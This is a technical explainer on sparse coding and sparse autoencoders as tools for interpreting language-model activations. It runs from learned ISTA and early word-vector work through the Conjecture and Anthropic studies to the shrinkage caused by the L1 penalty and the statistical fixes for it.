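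*Learning Efficient Structured Sparse Models* (2012) explains that the purpose of such encoders was to make sparse coding fast enough for real-time use. It also reports the main objection to them, which came from Karol Gregor and LeCun in 2010: general-purpose networks approximated the codes rather poorly. Gregor and LeCun proposed giving the encoder the structure of a solver instead. Their starting point was the ISTA update, which one can rearrange as

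f ← soft(Ax + Sf, θ), where A = Dᵀ/L, S = I − DᵀD/L and θ = λ/L.

The matrix A compares the input with the atoms. S carries the current code forward and subtracts the overlap between active atoms, which makes them compete. Learned ISTA runs the update a small, fixed number of times, with each iteration as one layer of a network, and treats A, S and θ as trainable weights. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's output and the correct codes, which ordinary ISTA computes for each training input.

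*Ada-LISTA* (2020) describes the resulting speed-up over both ISTA and FISTA as substantial. Gregor and LeCun also built a version from coordinate descent, a solver that changes one coefficient at a time, and it matched that solver's accuracy with about a tenth of the computation. The trained network is faster because it specialises, approximating codes well only for inputs like those in its training data, whereas ISTA works for any input. For interpretability, this trade-off is reasonable provided the training text resembles the text people later want to analyse.

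However, Learned ISTA does not solve the problem of learning a dictionary for a language model. *Learned Greedy Method (LGM)* (2020) points out that, in its original form, it assumes D is already known. It also trains on examples that a solver must first solve. Size is another obstacle, because S has m² entries. With 131,072 atoms, S would be as large as the 69 GB table of inner products, and every entry would be a trainable weight.

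*Learned Greedy Method* also describes an alternative that needs no solved examples, which is to add a decoder and train the whole network to reconstruct its input. Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes at Stanford had already made this approach widely known, under the name sparse autoencoder, for an encoder with one layer. The hidden units in those notes had outputs between 0 and 1, and the sparsity penalty compared each unit's average output q over the training set with a small target p, such as 0.05:

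p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With p = 0.05, the penalty is 0.09 for a unit with an average output of 0.2 and 0.04 for one with an average of 0.01. It grows without limit as the average approaches zero, so unlike an L1 penalty, it also discourages units from becoming inactive. But it constrains only each unit's average over many inputs, so the code for any single input need not be sparse. The outputs also never reach exactly zero.

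Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey's k-sparse autoencoder of 2013 computes Dᵀx plus a bias, keeps the k largest values, sets the rest to zero and reconstructs the input from what remains. This directly limits the L0 of each code to k, without a penalty term. When k was small, some units were rarely or never among the k largest, so Makhzani and Frey began training with a larger k and reduced it gradually.

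Researchers used these early autoencoders mainly to extract features from images for classifiers. Bricken and colleagues combined the ReLU and the L1 penalty with training on reconstruction alone, so they used no solver at any stage. They describe their encoder as a linear, amortised approximation to more powerful sparse coding algorithms. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) formalises this description by defining a sparse autoencoder as sparse coding restricted to the codes that its encoder can produce. This restriction makes the autoencoder fast, but its encoder may be unable to produce the best code.

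### One step of ISTA is a ReLU layer

The connection between the encoder and ISTA is exact for a single step. ISTA normally starts from f = 0, as *Sparse Coding with Multi-Layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* (2021) notes. The term Sf is then zero, and only Ax remains. *SC-VAE* (2023) gives the same matrix, A = Dᵀ/L, in its description of learned ISTA. For non-negative coefficients, the soft threshold is a ReLU with a bias of −λ/L, so the first step gives

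f = max(Dᵀx/L − λ/L, 0) = ReLU(Wx + b), with W = Dᵀ/L and every bias equal to −λ/L.

This is a sparse autoencoder's encoder with two restrictions. The encoder weights W are tied to the decoder weights D, so W is the transpose of D up to a common scale, and all latents share one threshold. Subtracting the offset c from x first changes nothing else.

One step is enough when the atoms are perpendicular, but when they overlap, a single step leaves out all the competition between them, because that competition happens through S. In the earlier example with x = (1.2, 1.6), the first iteration of ISTA activated all three atoms, and the next 45 removed the two wrong ones. A one-layer encoder has no further iterations, so its weights and biases must exclude the wrong atoms. Training is essential because, according to *Learning Efficient Structured Sparse Models*, solvers that stop after a few steps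 without learning are typically useless.

### Tied and untied weights

The same three atoms, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), show a limitation of tied weights. The encoder should activate only the first latent for the input x = d₁ and only the third for x = 2d₃. With tied weights, which latents activate depends on the inner products of the input with the atoms.

| Input | d₁·x | d₂·x | d₃·x | Shared thresholds that leave only the right latent active |
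|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ = (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | At least 0.6 and below 1 |
| 2d₃ = (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 | At least 1.6 and below 2 |

The two ranges do not overlap, so no shared threshold works for both inputs. Rescaling the encoder weights would scale both ranges equally, so they still would not overlap. Giving each latent its own threshold would also fail, because the first latent has to be active when its inner product is 1 and inactive when it is 1.2, but a ReLU's output never falls as its input rises.

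Untied weights let the encoder detect a feature along a different direction from the one the decoder uses to represent it.

| Latent | Encoder weights | Bias | Output for d₁ | Output for d₂ | Output for 2d₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.75) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (−1.33, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1.33) | −1.33 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All three codes are now correct. The encoder weights of the first two latents are perpendicular to d₃, so d₃ does not affect those latents, however strong it is. Their decoder atoms are still d₁ and d₂, so the reconstruction does not change.

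The third latent is less reliable, giving 0.33 instead of 1 for the input d₃ and 0.67 instead of 0 for the input 2d₁. Other weights could correct these errors, but no weights can make a single ReLU latent respond to d₃ and stay at zero for d₁ and d₂ at every strength. Staying at zero requires a bias of zero or less and encoder weights whose inner products with d₁ and d₂ are not positive. Since d₃ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, the inner product with d₃ is then not positive either, so the latent never responds to d₃. ISTA can separate these cases because, in its later iterations, active atoms lower the coefficients of atoms that overlap with them.

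Bricken and colleagues observed a similar arrangement in trained autoencoders. Three of their latents responded to different kinds of text in base64, an encoding that represents data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The three atoms were close together, but their encoder weights pointed further apart, which helped to distinguish the kinds of text. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder weights and its atom. Tying the encoder weights to the atoms would halve the number of large matrices to store, and had long been common in autoencoders with one hidden layer. Bricken and colleagues left them untied because this let the encoder represent more.

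## From word vectors to the first sparse autoencoders on language models

Researchers applied sparse coding to word embeddings several years before they applied it to the activations of language models. Word embeddings are much easier to decompose because each word has only one vector, so a vocabulary of 60,000 words gives only 60,000 vectors, few enough for a slow solver.

### Sparse codes for word vectors

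Manaal Faruqui and colleagues (2015) used L1 sparse coding to turn existing word vectors into longer, sparse codes. For 300-dimensional vectors, they learned 3,000 atoms. They used a word intrusion test to check whether people could interpret the new dimensions. Annotators saw several words with large values in one dimension and one word with a small value, and had to pick the odd one out. They succeeded 71% of the time with the sparse codes and 57% with the original vectors.

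Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2018) studied words with several senses, such as "tie", which has a single vector for the garment, the drawn match and the act of fastening. They argued that such a word's vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if each were a separate word, so sparse coding should be able to separate the senses. To test the weighted-sum claim, they replaced two unrelated words with one artificial word throughout a body of text, and found that its vector was close to a weighted sum of the two original vectors. They then ran K-SVD on 300-dimensional word vectors, with 2,000 atoms and at most five active per word. Most atoms lay close to the vectors of words on a single topic, and the atoms in a word's code often matched its senses.

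In 2018, Anant Subramanian and colleagues published SPINE, which used an autoencoder in place of the solver. The autoencoder turned 300-dimensional word vectors into codes of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1. One penalty limited each unit's average activity, and another pushed individual outputs towards 0 or 1. Annotators did much better on the intrusion test with SPINE's dimensions than with those from Faruqui and colleagues' method.

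Zhang and colleagues (2019), a group that included Olshausen, used sparse coding to visualise word embeddings. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the word "apple" as an example. The word's sparse code has a coefficient of 0.22 for an atom about mobile phones and IT, 0.16 for one about fruit, 0.11 for organisms and 0.09 for desserts. The code includes both the fruit and the company because one vector represents both meanings. The remaining term, with a coefficient of 0.42, covers what the named atoms leave out.

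### Dictionary learning on a transformer

A transformer produces a different vector for "apple" in each sentence and at each layer. Yun and colleagues, who included Olshausen and LeCun, decomposed these vectors in BERT, a 12-layer language model with 768-dimensional activations. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, they expected information from early layers to persist in later ones, so they learned one dictionary for all the layers. They say such dictionaries are typically overcomplete, but Bricken and colleagues describe this one as undercomplete, meaning it had fewer atoms than dimensions.

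For each batch of 200 vectors, FISTA found non-negative L1 codes, then a single step updated the atoms. FISTA ran for 1,000 iterations, although 300 were usually enough. Frequent words such as "the" received less weight so they would not dominate the dictionary. Training ran for 200,000 steps and computed 40 million codes in about two days on one Nvidia 1080 Ti. At that rate, processing the 8 billion activations in Bricken and colleagues' dataset would have taken more than a year.

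One atom showed how BERT separates the meanings of "left". In the input embeddings, the atom responded about equally to all its meanings. By layer 4, it responded mainly when "left" was a verb, as in "he left the house". A classifier that used only this atom's coefficient identified the verb with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech.

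Other atoms responded to longer patterns. One responded to measurements followed by a conversion in parentheses, such as inches followed by centimetres. None of its 200 strongest examples fitted this pattern at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. Another atom responded to passages that repeated themselves, whatever the words were.

Yun and colleagues also wrote new sentences to test their descriptions. An atom for strings of adjectives had a coefficient of 9.5 on one of its strongest examples. The coefficient was 9.2 when they substituted different adjectives, 5.3 when they masked most of the adjectives, and 0 for an unrelated sentence.

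Most of Yun and colleagues' evidence, however, came from the examples that activated each atom most strongly. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons appear to respond to only one thing when judged only by their strongest examples. Yun and colleagues also did not alter any coefficients to see how BERT's output would change, so their results do not show that BERT uses the atoms.

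### Recovering known features with an autoencoder

Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition gave researchers a new reason to look for overcomplete dictionaries. In December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company, reported an experiment on artificial data with known features in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They chose 512 random directions in 256 dimensions as the true features. Each data vector combined about five of them on average, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Some features were much more common than others. The researchers also meant some features to occur together more often, but their procedure correlated the features' probabilities rather than their presence.

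The autoencoder had one ReLU layer as its encoder, atoms of length one, and an L1 penalty on the code. To compare its atoms with the true features, they used the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each of the p true features gᵢ, this measure takes the cosine similarity with the closest atom, then averages the results:

MMCS = (1/p) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, dⱼ).

A score of 1 means that every feature has an atom pointing in exactly the same direction. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the true features were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and PCA returned (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The best similarities are 0.8, 0.8 and 1, so the MMCS is 0.87, even though PCA found only one of the three features. High scores are much less likely to arise by chance in 256 dimensions, where a dictionary of 512 random directions would score about 0.2. But the MMCS does not penalize surplus atoms, so a dictionary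 that contained every true feature and thousands of meaningless directions would still score 1.

The autoencoder recovered almost all the features. This slightly surprised Sharkey and colleagues, who had thought the autoencoder might reconstruct the data well using other directions. With 512 atoms, it recovered the features for L1 coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3. Smaller coefficients gave accurate reconstructions but did not recover the features, and larger ones left too few latents active.

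Too much sparsity can also be hard to detect. In later toy experiments, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that an autoencoder with too few active latents can mix correlated features. It then reconstructs the data better than an equally sparse autoencoder with the correct features, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would select the wrong dictionary.

Sharkey and colleagues then fixed the L1 coefficient at 0.1 and varied the number of atoms. Dictionaries with one to eight times as many atoms as true features recovered the features almost completely, though the score fell slowly as the dictionary grew. This was encouraging because nobody knows how many features a real network has.

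Larger dictionaries also seemed to need larger L1 coefficients. At least part of this effect came from dividing the L1 norm by the number of atoms, a choice that Sharkey later called "pretty silly". If the same few latents are active in dictionaries of 512 and 1,024 atoms, the result of this division is half as large for the larger dictionary, so the coefficient must double to keep the penalty the same.

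*SynthSAEBench* (2026) criticises earlier toy experiments for typically using fewer than ten features, with unrealistic characteristics. This experiment used 512 features, but its data were constructed as sparse sums of fixed directions, and a real network's activations may not have that structure.

### The first attempts on language models

A language model's true features are unknown, so Sharkey and colleagues looked for other signs that a dictionary had recovered them. In the toy data, recovery was good over a range of L1 coefficients where the reconstruction error and the L1 norm both stayed almost constant, and in the largest dictionaries that had no dead latents.

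Another sign that a dictionary had found the true features was its agreement with other dictionaries. Two dictionaries that have both found the true features must agree, whereas two unsuccessful ones will probably differ. The researchers therefore computed the MMCS between each dictionary and the larger ones, and found that in the toy data it peaked near the right settings. Agreement does not prove success, however, because a dictionary that is too small might learn only the most common features and would then agree with every larger dictionary that also contained them.

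They tried the method on the MLP activations of a language model with six layers, 31 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Unlike with the toy data, dictionaries of different sizes had little in common, and even the largest had no dead latents. If dead latents appear only once a dictionary has more atoms than there are features, the model had more than 100,000 features, or about 400 per dimension. The researchers called this evidence very weak. Sharkey later strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough, and regretted giving a number because many readers had taken it too seriously.

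In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge repeated the work on a smaller scale in *Minor sparse coding update*. Their new toy data had eight times as many features as dimensions, and their new language model had a residual stream of only 16 dimensions. The results from the toy data and the language model were much more alike this time. The researchers tentatively estimated that one MLP layer with 64 neurons had between 512 and 1,024 features.

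Some latents had clear meanings, such as the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", or the 9 in years that begin with 19. But Sharkey and colleagues labelled six of a random sample of 31 as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic. Others appear to mix meanings, including one for the word "parking" and the token "Im".

Conjecture's code was proprietary, so other researchers wrote their own. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) reproduced the toy results with public code and mentions two other replications, one of them by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023) found that smaller dictionaries trained on a miniature transformer agreed well with larger ones, which had not been the case in the first attempt on a language model.

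### Pythia and automated interpretability scores

Some of the people who had replicated this work then joined Sharkey in applying it to models that others had trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models with residual streams of 512 and 1,024 dimensions.

Their autoencoder had tied weights. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the one that represents it, and tying the weights left no doubt about which to interpret. Tying reduced performance on MLP activations but not on the residual stream. Training on 5 to 50 million activations took less than an hour on one Nvidia A40.

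To measure interpretability without reading thousands of latents themselves, they adapted a method that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons:

1. Record the latent's activity on 50,000 short fragments of text.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the fragments that activate it most, and ask for a description.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5, and ask it to predict the latent's activity on ten other fragments, five that activate it strongly and five chosen at random.
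4. Use the correlation between predicted and actual activity as the score.

Among the first five latents for layer 1, one for the number 5 scored 0.57, one for the letter W scored 0.55, one for parts of names scored 0.33, and one for legal terms scored 0.19. The fifth had the vague description "actions performed by a subject or object" and scored −0.11, so its description was useless for prediction. "Highly interpretable" in the paper's title is therefore best understood as meaning more interpretable than the results of other methods.

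Cunningham and colleagues compared their latents with random directions, the residual stream's own coordinates, principal components and independent components (ICA), using 150 directions for each method. The latents scored much higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but by layer 4 ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the latents were barely better than the alternatives. ICA was trained on less data because it converged slowly.

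Sparse autoencoders may work less well in later layers, or the scoring method may underrate the latents there, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Latents in later layers are often easiest to describe by the tokens they make more likely, but GPT-4 was given only the text that activated them. For example, one latent in the last layer activated inside parentheses and made a closing parenthesis more likely.

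The encoder's negative bias could have made the comparison unfair, because it silences weak activity and may leave a simpler pattern to describe. *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* (2023), an earlier report from the same project, tested this. With the bias removed, latents still scored higher than random directions and the original coordinates. Adding a similar threshold to random directions made no noticeable difference.

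However, Cunningham and colleagues found similar scores for dictionaries with fewer atoms than dimensions, so high scores do not show that a model has more features than dimensions. The larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, which suggests that their additional atoms captured information that the smaller dictionaries missed.

They also tested whether the latents affected the model's output. Pythia-410M read sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, where the expected next word is "Bob". The researchers then ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and copied some of the resulting coefficients into the original run:

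x′ = x + Σⱼ (f̄ⱼ − fⱼ)dⱼ.

Here f̄ⱼ is a latent's coefficient in the Vanessa version, fⱼ is its coefficient in the original, and the sum includes only the latents being changed. They selected these with an automated search, run separately for each method. It took fewer latents than principal components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the Vanessa version. A dictionary trained without the L1 penalty had no advantage over principal components, so the benefit came from sparsity rather than from the autoencoder itself.

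The reconstructions left out information that the model used to predict the next token. Replacing the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions raised its perplexity from 25 to 40. This is a large increase, because perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would make the next token as hard to predict. The method also worked poorly on the later MLP layers, where so many latents were dead that the remaining dictionary was sometimes not overcomplete.

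As Cunningham and colleagues increased the L1 coefficient, sparsity rose and accuracy fell smoothly. Unlike in the toy data, no value was clearly correct. They regarded this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose activations into a sparse code.

### A one-layer transformer in detail

Bricken and colleagues published their study a few weeks later, in October 2023. They credit Sharkey and colleagues with focusing on dictionary learning, especially sparse autoencoders, while Anthropic was still exploring dictionary learning as one of several approaches. They describe Cunningham and colleagues' work as a parallel investigation with many of the same findings.

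"Towards Monosemanticity" examined one very small model in much more depth. This was the one-layer transformer described earlier, trained on 100 billion tokens. The paper's dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, but most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096. A second transformer was trained from a different random start to see whether the same features would appear.

In a one-layer model, multiplying an atom by the weights that follow the MLP gives its approximate effect on the logits, the scores the model assigns to each possible next token. The autoencoder does not use those weights in training, so the effects are a separate check on what a latent means.

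One latent responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Arabic accounted for 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. This share rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when it was strongly active. The latent made Arabic characters more likely as the next token, and setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting them. Forcing it to its highest observed value after the numbers 1 to 10 made the model continue in Arabic script. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The second transformer had a matching latent, with a correlation of 0.91 between their activations.

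Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked this example because a computer can recognise Arabic characters, which made it easy to check. To judge more typical latents, one of the researchers scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The score reflected how confident and specific the explanation was and how well it fitted both the activating text and the effect on the output. He looked at examples from the whole range of activity and made 412 ratings across 162 latents and neurons.

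They also automated the judgement by having Claude write a description of each latent or neuron and then use the description to predict its activity on new text. In a separate test, Claude used the same description to decide whether a given token was among those the latent or neuron promoted most.

| Measure | Latents | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median human score (above 8 is "quite interpretable") | 12 | 0 |
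| Claude's accuracy at identifying promoted tokens (chance is 50%) | 74% | 58% |
| Median correlation with the closest match in the second transformer | 0.72 | 0.46 |

Claude's predictions of activity were also better for latents than for neurons. A human score of 0 means the researcher could not guess what a neuron represented. Latents made less sense when they were only weakly active. Bricken and colleagues suggest this could happen if an atom points at a slight angle to the true feature. Such scores alone cannot show that a dictionary reflects what a model has learned, since *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later found similarly interpretable latents in randomly initialized transformers and trained ones.

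Replacing the MLP activations with their reconstructions preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, measured as

1 − (loss with the reconstruction − original loss)/(loss without the MLP − original loss).

With 131,072 latents and a suitable L1 penalty, the figure rose to 94.5%. But deleting the whole MLP is a severe intervention, so there can be a noticeable loss of quality even when the percentage is high. Bricken and colleagues also expected a long tail of rare features, with each further improvement requiring more latents than the last.

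Some latents seemed to interact across successive tokens, though nobody had trained them to do so. One responded to words in capitals and made an underscore more likely as the next token. The underscore then activated another latent, which made more capitals likely. Together they could produce variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE.

In his replication, Neel Nanda also found that a significant fraction of the latents were interpretable. Only 4% of the atoms were well explained by a single neuron, and another 4% by two to ten neurons, so most were spread across many neurons.

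### Feature splitting

When Bricken and colleagues enlarged the dictionary, several narrower latents often replaced a single broad one. They called this feature splitting. With 512 latents, the dictionary had one that responded to all base64 text. With 4,096, it had three base64 latents, and with 16,384 it had many more.

One of the three responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The digit latent was much less likely to promote another digit, which made sense because the tokeniser usually merges two neighbouring digits into one token. The third was puzzling until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. They had not known that the model made this distinction and would not have thought to look for it without the dictionary.

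Splitting does not always produce a neat tree, because narrower latents can combine parts of several broader ones. Splitting can also explain why some latents seem pointless. In small dictionaries, some latents responded to every occurrence of a single token, such as the letter P at the start of a word, even though the model could have handled that token without the MLP. In larger dictionaries, separate latents responded to P in different contexts, and each had different effects on the model's next-token predictions.

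The researchers suggested that many true features form clusters with similar directions, partly because they have similar effects on the output. A small dictionary would have to cover each cluster with a few broad atoms, while a larger one could separate the features within it. If so, the exact number of atoms matters less than it seemed to in the toy experiments, and a small dictionary can summarize a larger one.

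But splitting could also come from the sparsity penalty. One dictionary had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Suppose the model represents "the" and "physics" as two perpendicular features, each with a strength of 1. Two separate atoms encode "the" in a physics text with an L1 norm of 2. A single atom pointing halfway between them encodes it with one coefficient of 1.41. The combined atom therefore has a lower L1 penalty, even though the model has no such feature.

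The drawback of combined atoms is that a hundred words and a hundred topics need 10,000 of them, one for each pair, compared with 200 separate atoms. This kind of splitting should therefore also increase with the size of the dictionary.

Bricken and colleagues considered this possibility but thought that the model represents some combinations separately. With only one feature for "the" and another for physics, the model would have to add their effects on the next token. With a dedicated feature for the combination, it could make a sharper prediction. They cited two latents as evidence that splitting reflects differences in the model's predictions. A broad latent for "the" in mathematics promoted words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier".

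This evidence is not decisive, because an atom's effects on the logits are approximately linear in a one-layer model. An artificial combination of "the" and "machine learning" would therefore also promote nouns from machine learning. Showing that the model has a dedicated feature would require finding an effect that differs from the sum of the two separate effects.

### Production models

In 2024, AI companies applied sparse autoencoders to their commercial models. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they fixed this latent's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

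The largest dictionary was still incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them.

Researchers at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. They found that reconstruction error fell predictably as they used more computation. Instead of using an L1 penalty, they kept only the k largest latents for each token, as Makhzani and Frey had done in 2013. They abandoned the penalty partly because it makes the coefficients of active latents too small.

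## Shrinkage: why the L1 penalty makes activations too small

The L1 penalty sets the coefficients of unneeded atoms to zero, as intended, but it also lowers the coefficients of the atoms that remain. This is why ISTA converged to 1.8d₃ for an input of exactly 2d₃. Interpretability researchers call this effect shrinkage, or feature suppression.

### One active atom

Suppose that x = gd, where the atom d has length one and g is the true strength of its feature. If the code uses only this atom, with a positive coefficient f, the objective is

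½(g − f)² + λf.

The derivative of the loss with respect to f is f − g + λ, which is zero at f = g − λ. With g = 2 and λ = 0.2, the best coefficient is 1.8. Lowering it from 2 to 1.8 increases the error term by 0.02 but reduces the penalty by 0.04. Lowering the coefficient slightly below g always reduces the loss, because the squared error is flat at its minimum while the penalty falls at a constant rate. The feature's frequency doesn't affect the best coefficient, since both terms are zero when the feature is absent.

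The amount of shrinkage depends on how the loss is written. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) omits the factor of ½ on the squared error, so in its example a penalty of 1 shrinks a true strength of 1 to 0.5. *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) also divides the squared error by the number of dimensions, n, which makes the penalty much stronger relative to the error.

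| Loss for one activation | Learned coefficient | Amount lost if λ = 0.002 and n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| ½‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁ | g − λ | 0.002 |
| ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁ | g − λ/2 | 0.001 |
| ‖x − x̂‖²/n + λ‖f‖₁ | g − nλ/2 | 0.512 |

The values of λ and n in the last column are the ones Wright and Sharkey used.

Because the reduction is a fixed amount, weak features lose proportionally more. A reduction of 0.2 takes 10% from a coefficient of 2 and 40% from a coefficient of 0.5, and sets a coefficient of 0.15 to zero. This also distorts the relative strengths of features. A feature with a coefficient of 2 is four times as strong as one with a coefficient of 0.5, but after shrinkage the coefficients are 1.8 and 0.3, so it appears six times as strong.

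The decoder could compensate by lengthening the atom to 1.11, since 1.8 × 1.11 ≈ 2, but the rule that atoms have length one prevents it. Dropping the rule would stop the penalty from enforcing sparsity. In 2024, Tom Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the rule with a penalty on fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, the coefficient times the atom's length. Atoms can then have any length, but the shrinkage remains, because the penalty applies to the atom's whole contribution to the reconstruction.

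### Several correlated atoms

When several atoms are active, the amount each one loses depends on how they overlap. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, give the formula. If S is the set of active atoms, D_S contains only those atoms and s lists the signs of their coefficients, the L1 solution is

f_S = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹(D_Sᵀx − λs).

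Without the λs term, this would be the ordinary least-squares fit. For two atoms with positive coefficients and a cosine similarity of c, the penalty lowers each coefficient by λ/(1 + c) from that fit. The reduction is λ for perpendicular atoms and 0.625λ for atoms with a cosine of 0.6, which is why the exact code 0.25d₁ + 1.25d₃ became 0.125d₁ + 1.125d₃ in the earlier example with λ = 0.2. For atoms with a cosine of −0.6, the reduction is 2.5λ, because the atoms partly cancel and lowering both coefficients together adds little reconstruction error.

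With three atoms, a coefficient can even come out too large. Suppose that d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular and a third atom has a cosine of 0.6 with both. If the true coefficients are all 1 and λ is 0.2, the L1 solution is 0.71, 0.71 and 1.14. The third coefficient grows because its atom can reconstruct part of both other atoms, while the penalty counts only one coefficient. Shrinkage therefore lowers the sum of the coefficients, but not necessarily each one.

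### What statisticians knew about the lasso

Statisticians had known about this bias for decades. "Lasso" stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". In *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties*, Fan and Li (2001) argued that a good penalty should leave large coefficients nearly unbiased, set small ones to zero, and give estimates that change continuously with the data. Among penalties of the form |f|^q, only L1 gives both sparsity and continuity, but it shifts every estimate by λ.

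The bias also affects which atoms the method selects. Suppose x is a sum of ten perpendicular atoms. Shrinkage leaves a residual of λ along each of them. A wrong atom with a cosine of 0.2 to each of the ten then has an inner product of 2λ with the residual. This exceeds the threshold of λ, so the L1 solution must include the wrong atom. Reducing λ does not help, because the residual and the threshold shrink together.

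*Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty* (Zhang, 2010) measured the effect in simulations with 300 observations and 200 correlated variables. With each method at its best penalty level, the lasso selected exactly the right variables in 88% of trials when ten variables mattered, but in 1% when 40 did. Zhang's less biased method did so in 98% and 83% of trials, respectively.

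The simplest remedy is to use the lasso to choose the atoms, then refit their coefficients by least squares without a penalty. In the three-atom example, this turns 1.8d₃ back into 2d₃. *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models* (2010) proves that the refitted estimates converge at least as fast as the lasso's and have a smaller bias, even if the lasso missed some of the right variables. But refitting cannot remove a wrong atom that the lasso selected. The relaxed lasso, in the simplified form that Hastie and colleagues use, takes a weighted average of the lasso and refitted coefficients, so the user can choose how much shrinkage to undo.

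Another approach is to penalise large coefficients less. *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization* (Candès, Wakin and Boyd, 2007) solves the L1 problem repeatedly, weighting each coefficient's penalty by 1/(|f| + ε), where f is the coefficient's previous value. With ε = 0.1, a coefficient of 1.8 gets a weight of 0.53 and a coefficient of 0.1 gets a weight of 5. In one test, they tried to recover a signal with 130 non-zero entries out of 512 from 256 measurements. Ordinary L1 minimisation missed 15 of the non-zero entries and gave non-zero values to 141 entries that should have been zero, but two rounds of reweighting recovered the signal exactly.

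Reweighting amounts to minimising a sum of logarithms, log(|f| + ε), which is not convex, so the method can get stuck in a poor local minimum. Olshausen and Field's logarithmic penalty of 1996 also had little effect on strong coefficients, so shrinkage became more of a problem when later work adopted L1. *Nonconvex Latent Optimally Partitioned Block-Sparse Recovery via Log-Sum and Minimax Concave Penalties* (2026) points out that a logarithmic penalty reduces the bias without eliminating it, because a logarithm never stops rising. Fan and Li's smoothly clipped absolute deviation (SCAD) penalty and Zhang's minimax concave penalty (MCP) are constant above a certain coefficient size, so they do not shrink larger coefficients.

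The most direct remedy is hard thresholding, which sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. However, a tiny change in the input can make a coefficient jump. The table shows each rule applied to a single atom with a threshold of 0.2. SCAD and MCP each have a second parameter, set to 3.7 for SCAD and 2 for MCP.

| Rule | dᵢ·x = 0.15 | dᵢ·x = 0.3 | dᵢ·x = 0.5 | dᵢ·x = 2 |
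|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft threshold (L1) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| SCAD | 0 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 2 |
| MCP | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Hard threshold | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 |

Shrinkage can help because it makes estimates less sensitive to noise. In Hastie and colleagues' simulations, the lasso generally predicted better than the best subset of variables when the data were noisy, and worse when they were not. The relaxed lasso did about as well as the better method in both cases.

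### Rescaling a trained autoencoder

Wright and Sharkey trained autoencoders with 2,048 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-70M and checked them for shrinkage. On average, the reconstructions were 84% to 89% as long as the original activations in the first five of the model's six layers, and 99.5% as long in the last layer.

To correct this, they multiplied each latent's output by a trainable scale factor and continued training without the L1 penalty. They froze the encoder because training any part of it made the codes much less sparse. This kept each token's set of active latents unchanged. Adjusting only the scale factors and the decoder's offset reduced the squared error by about 6% and removed 16% of the increase in perplexity caused by using reconstructions. Adjusting the atoms as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%.

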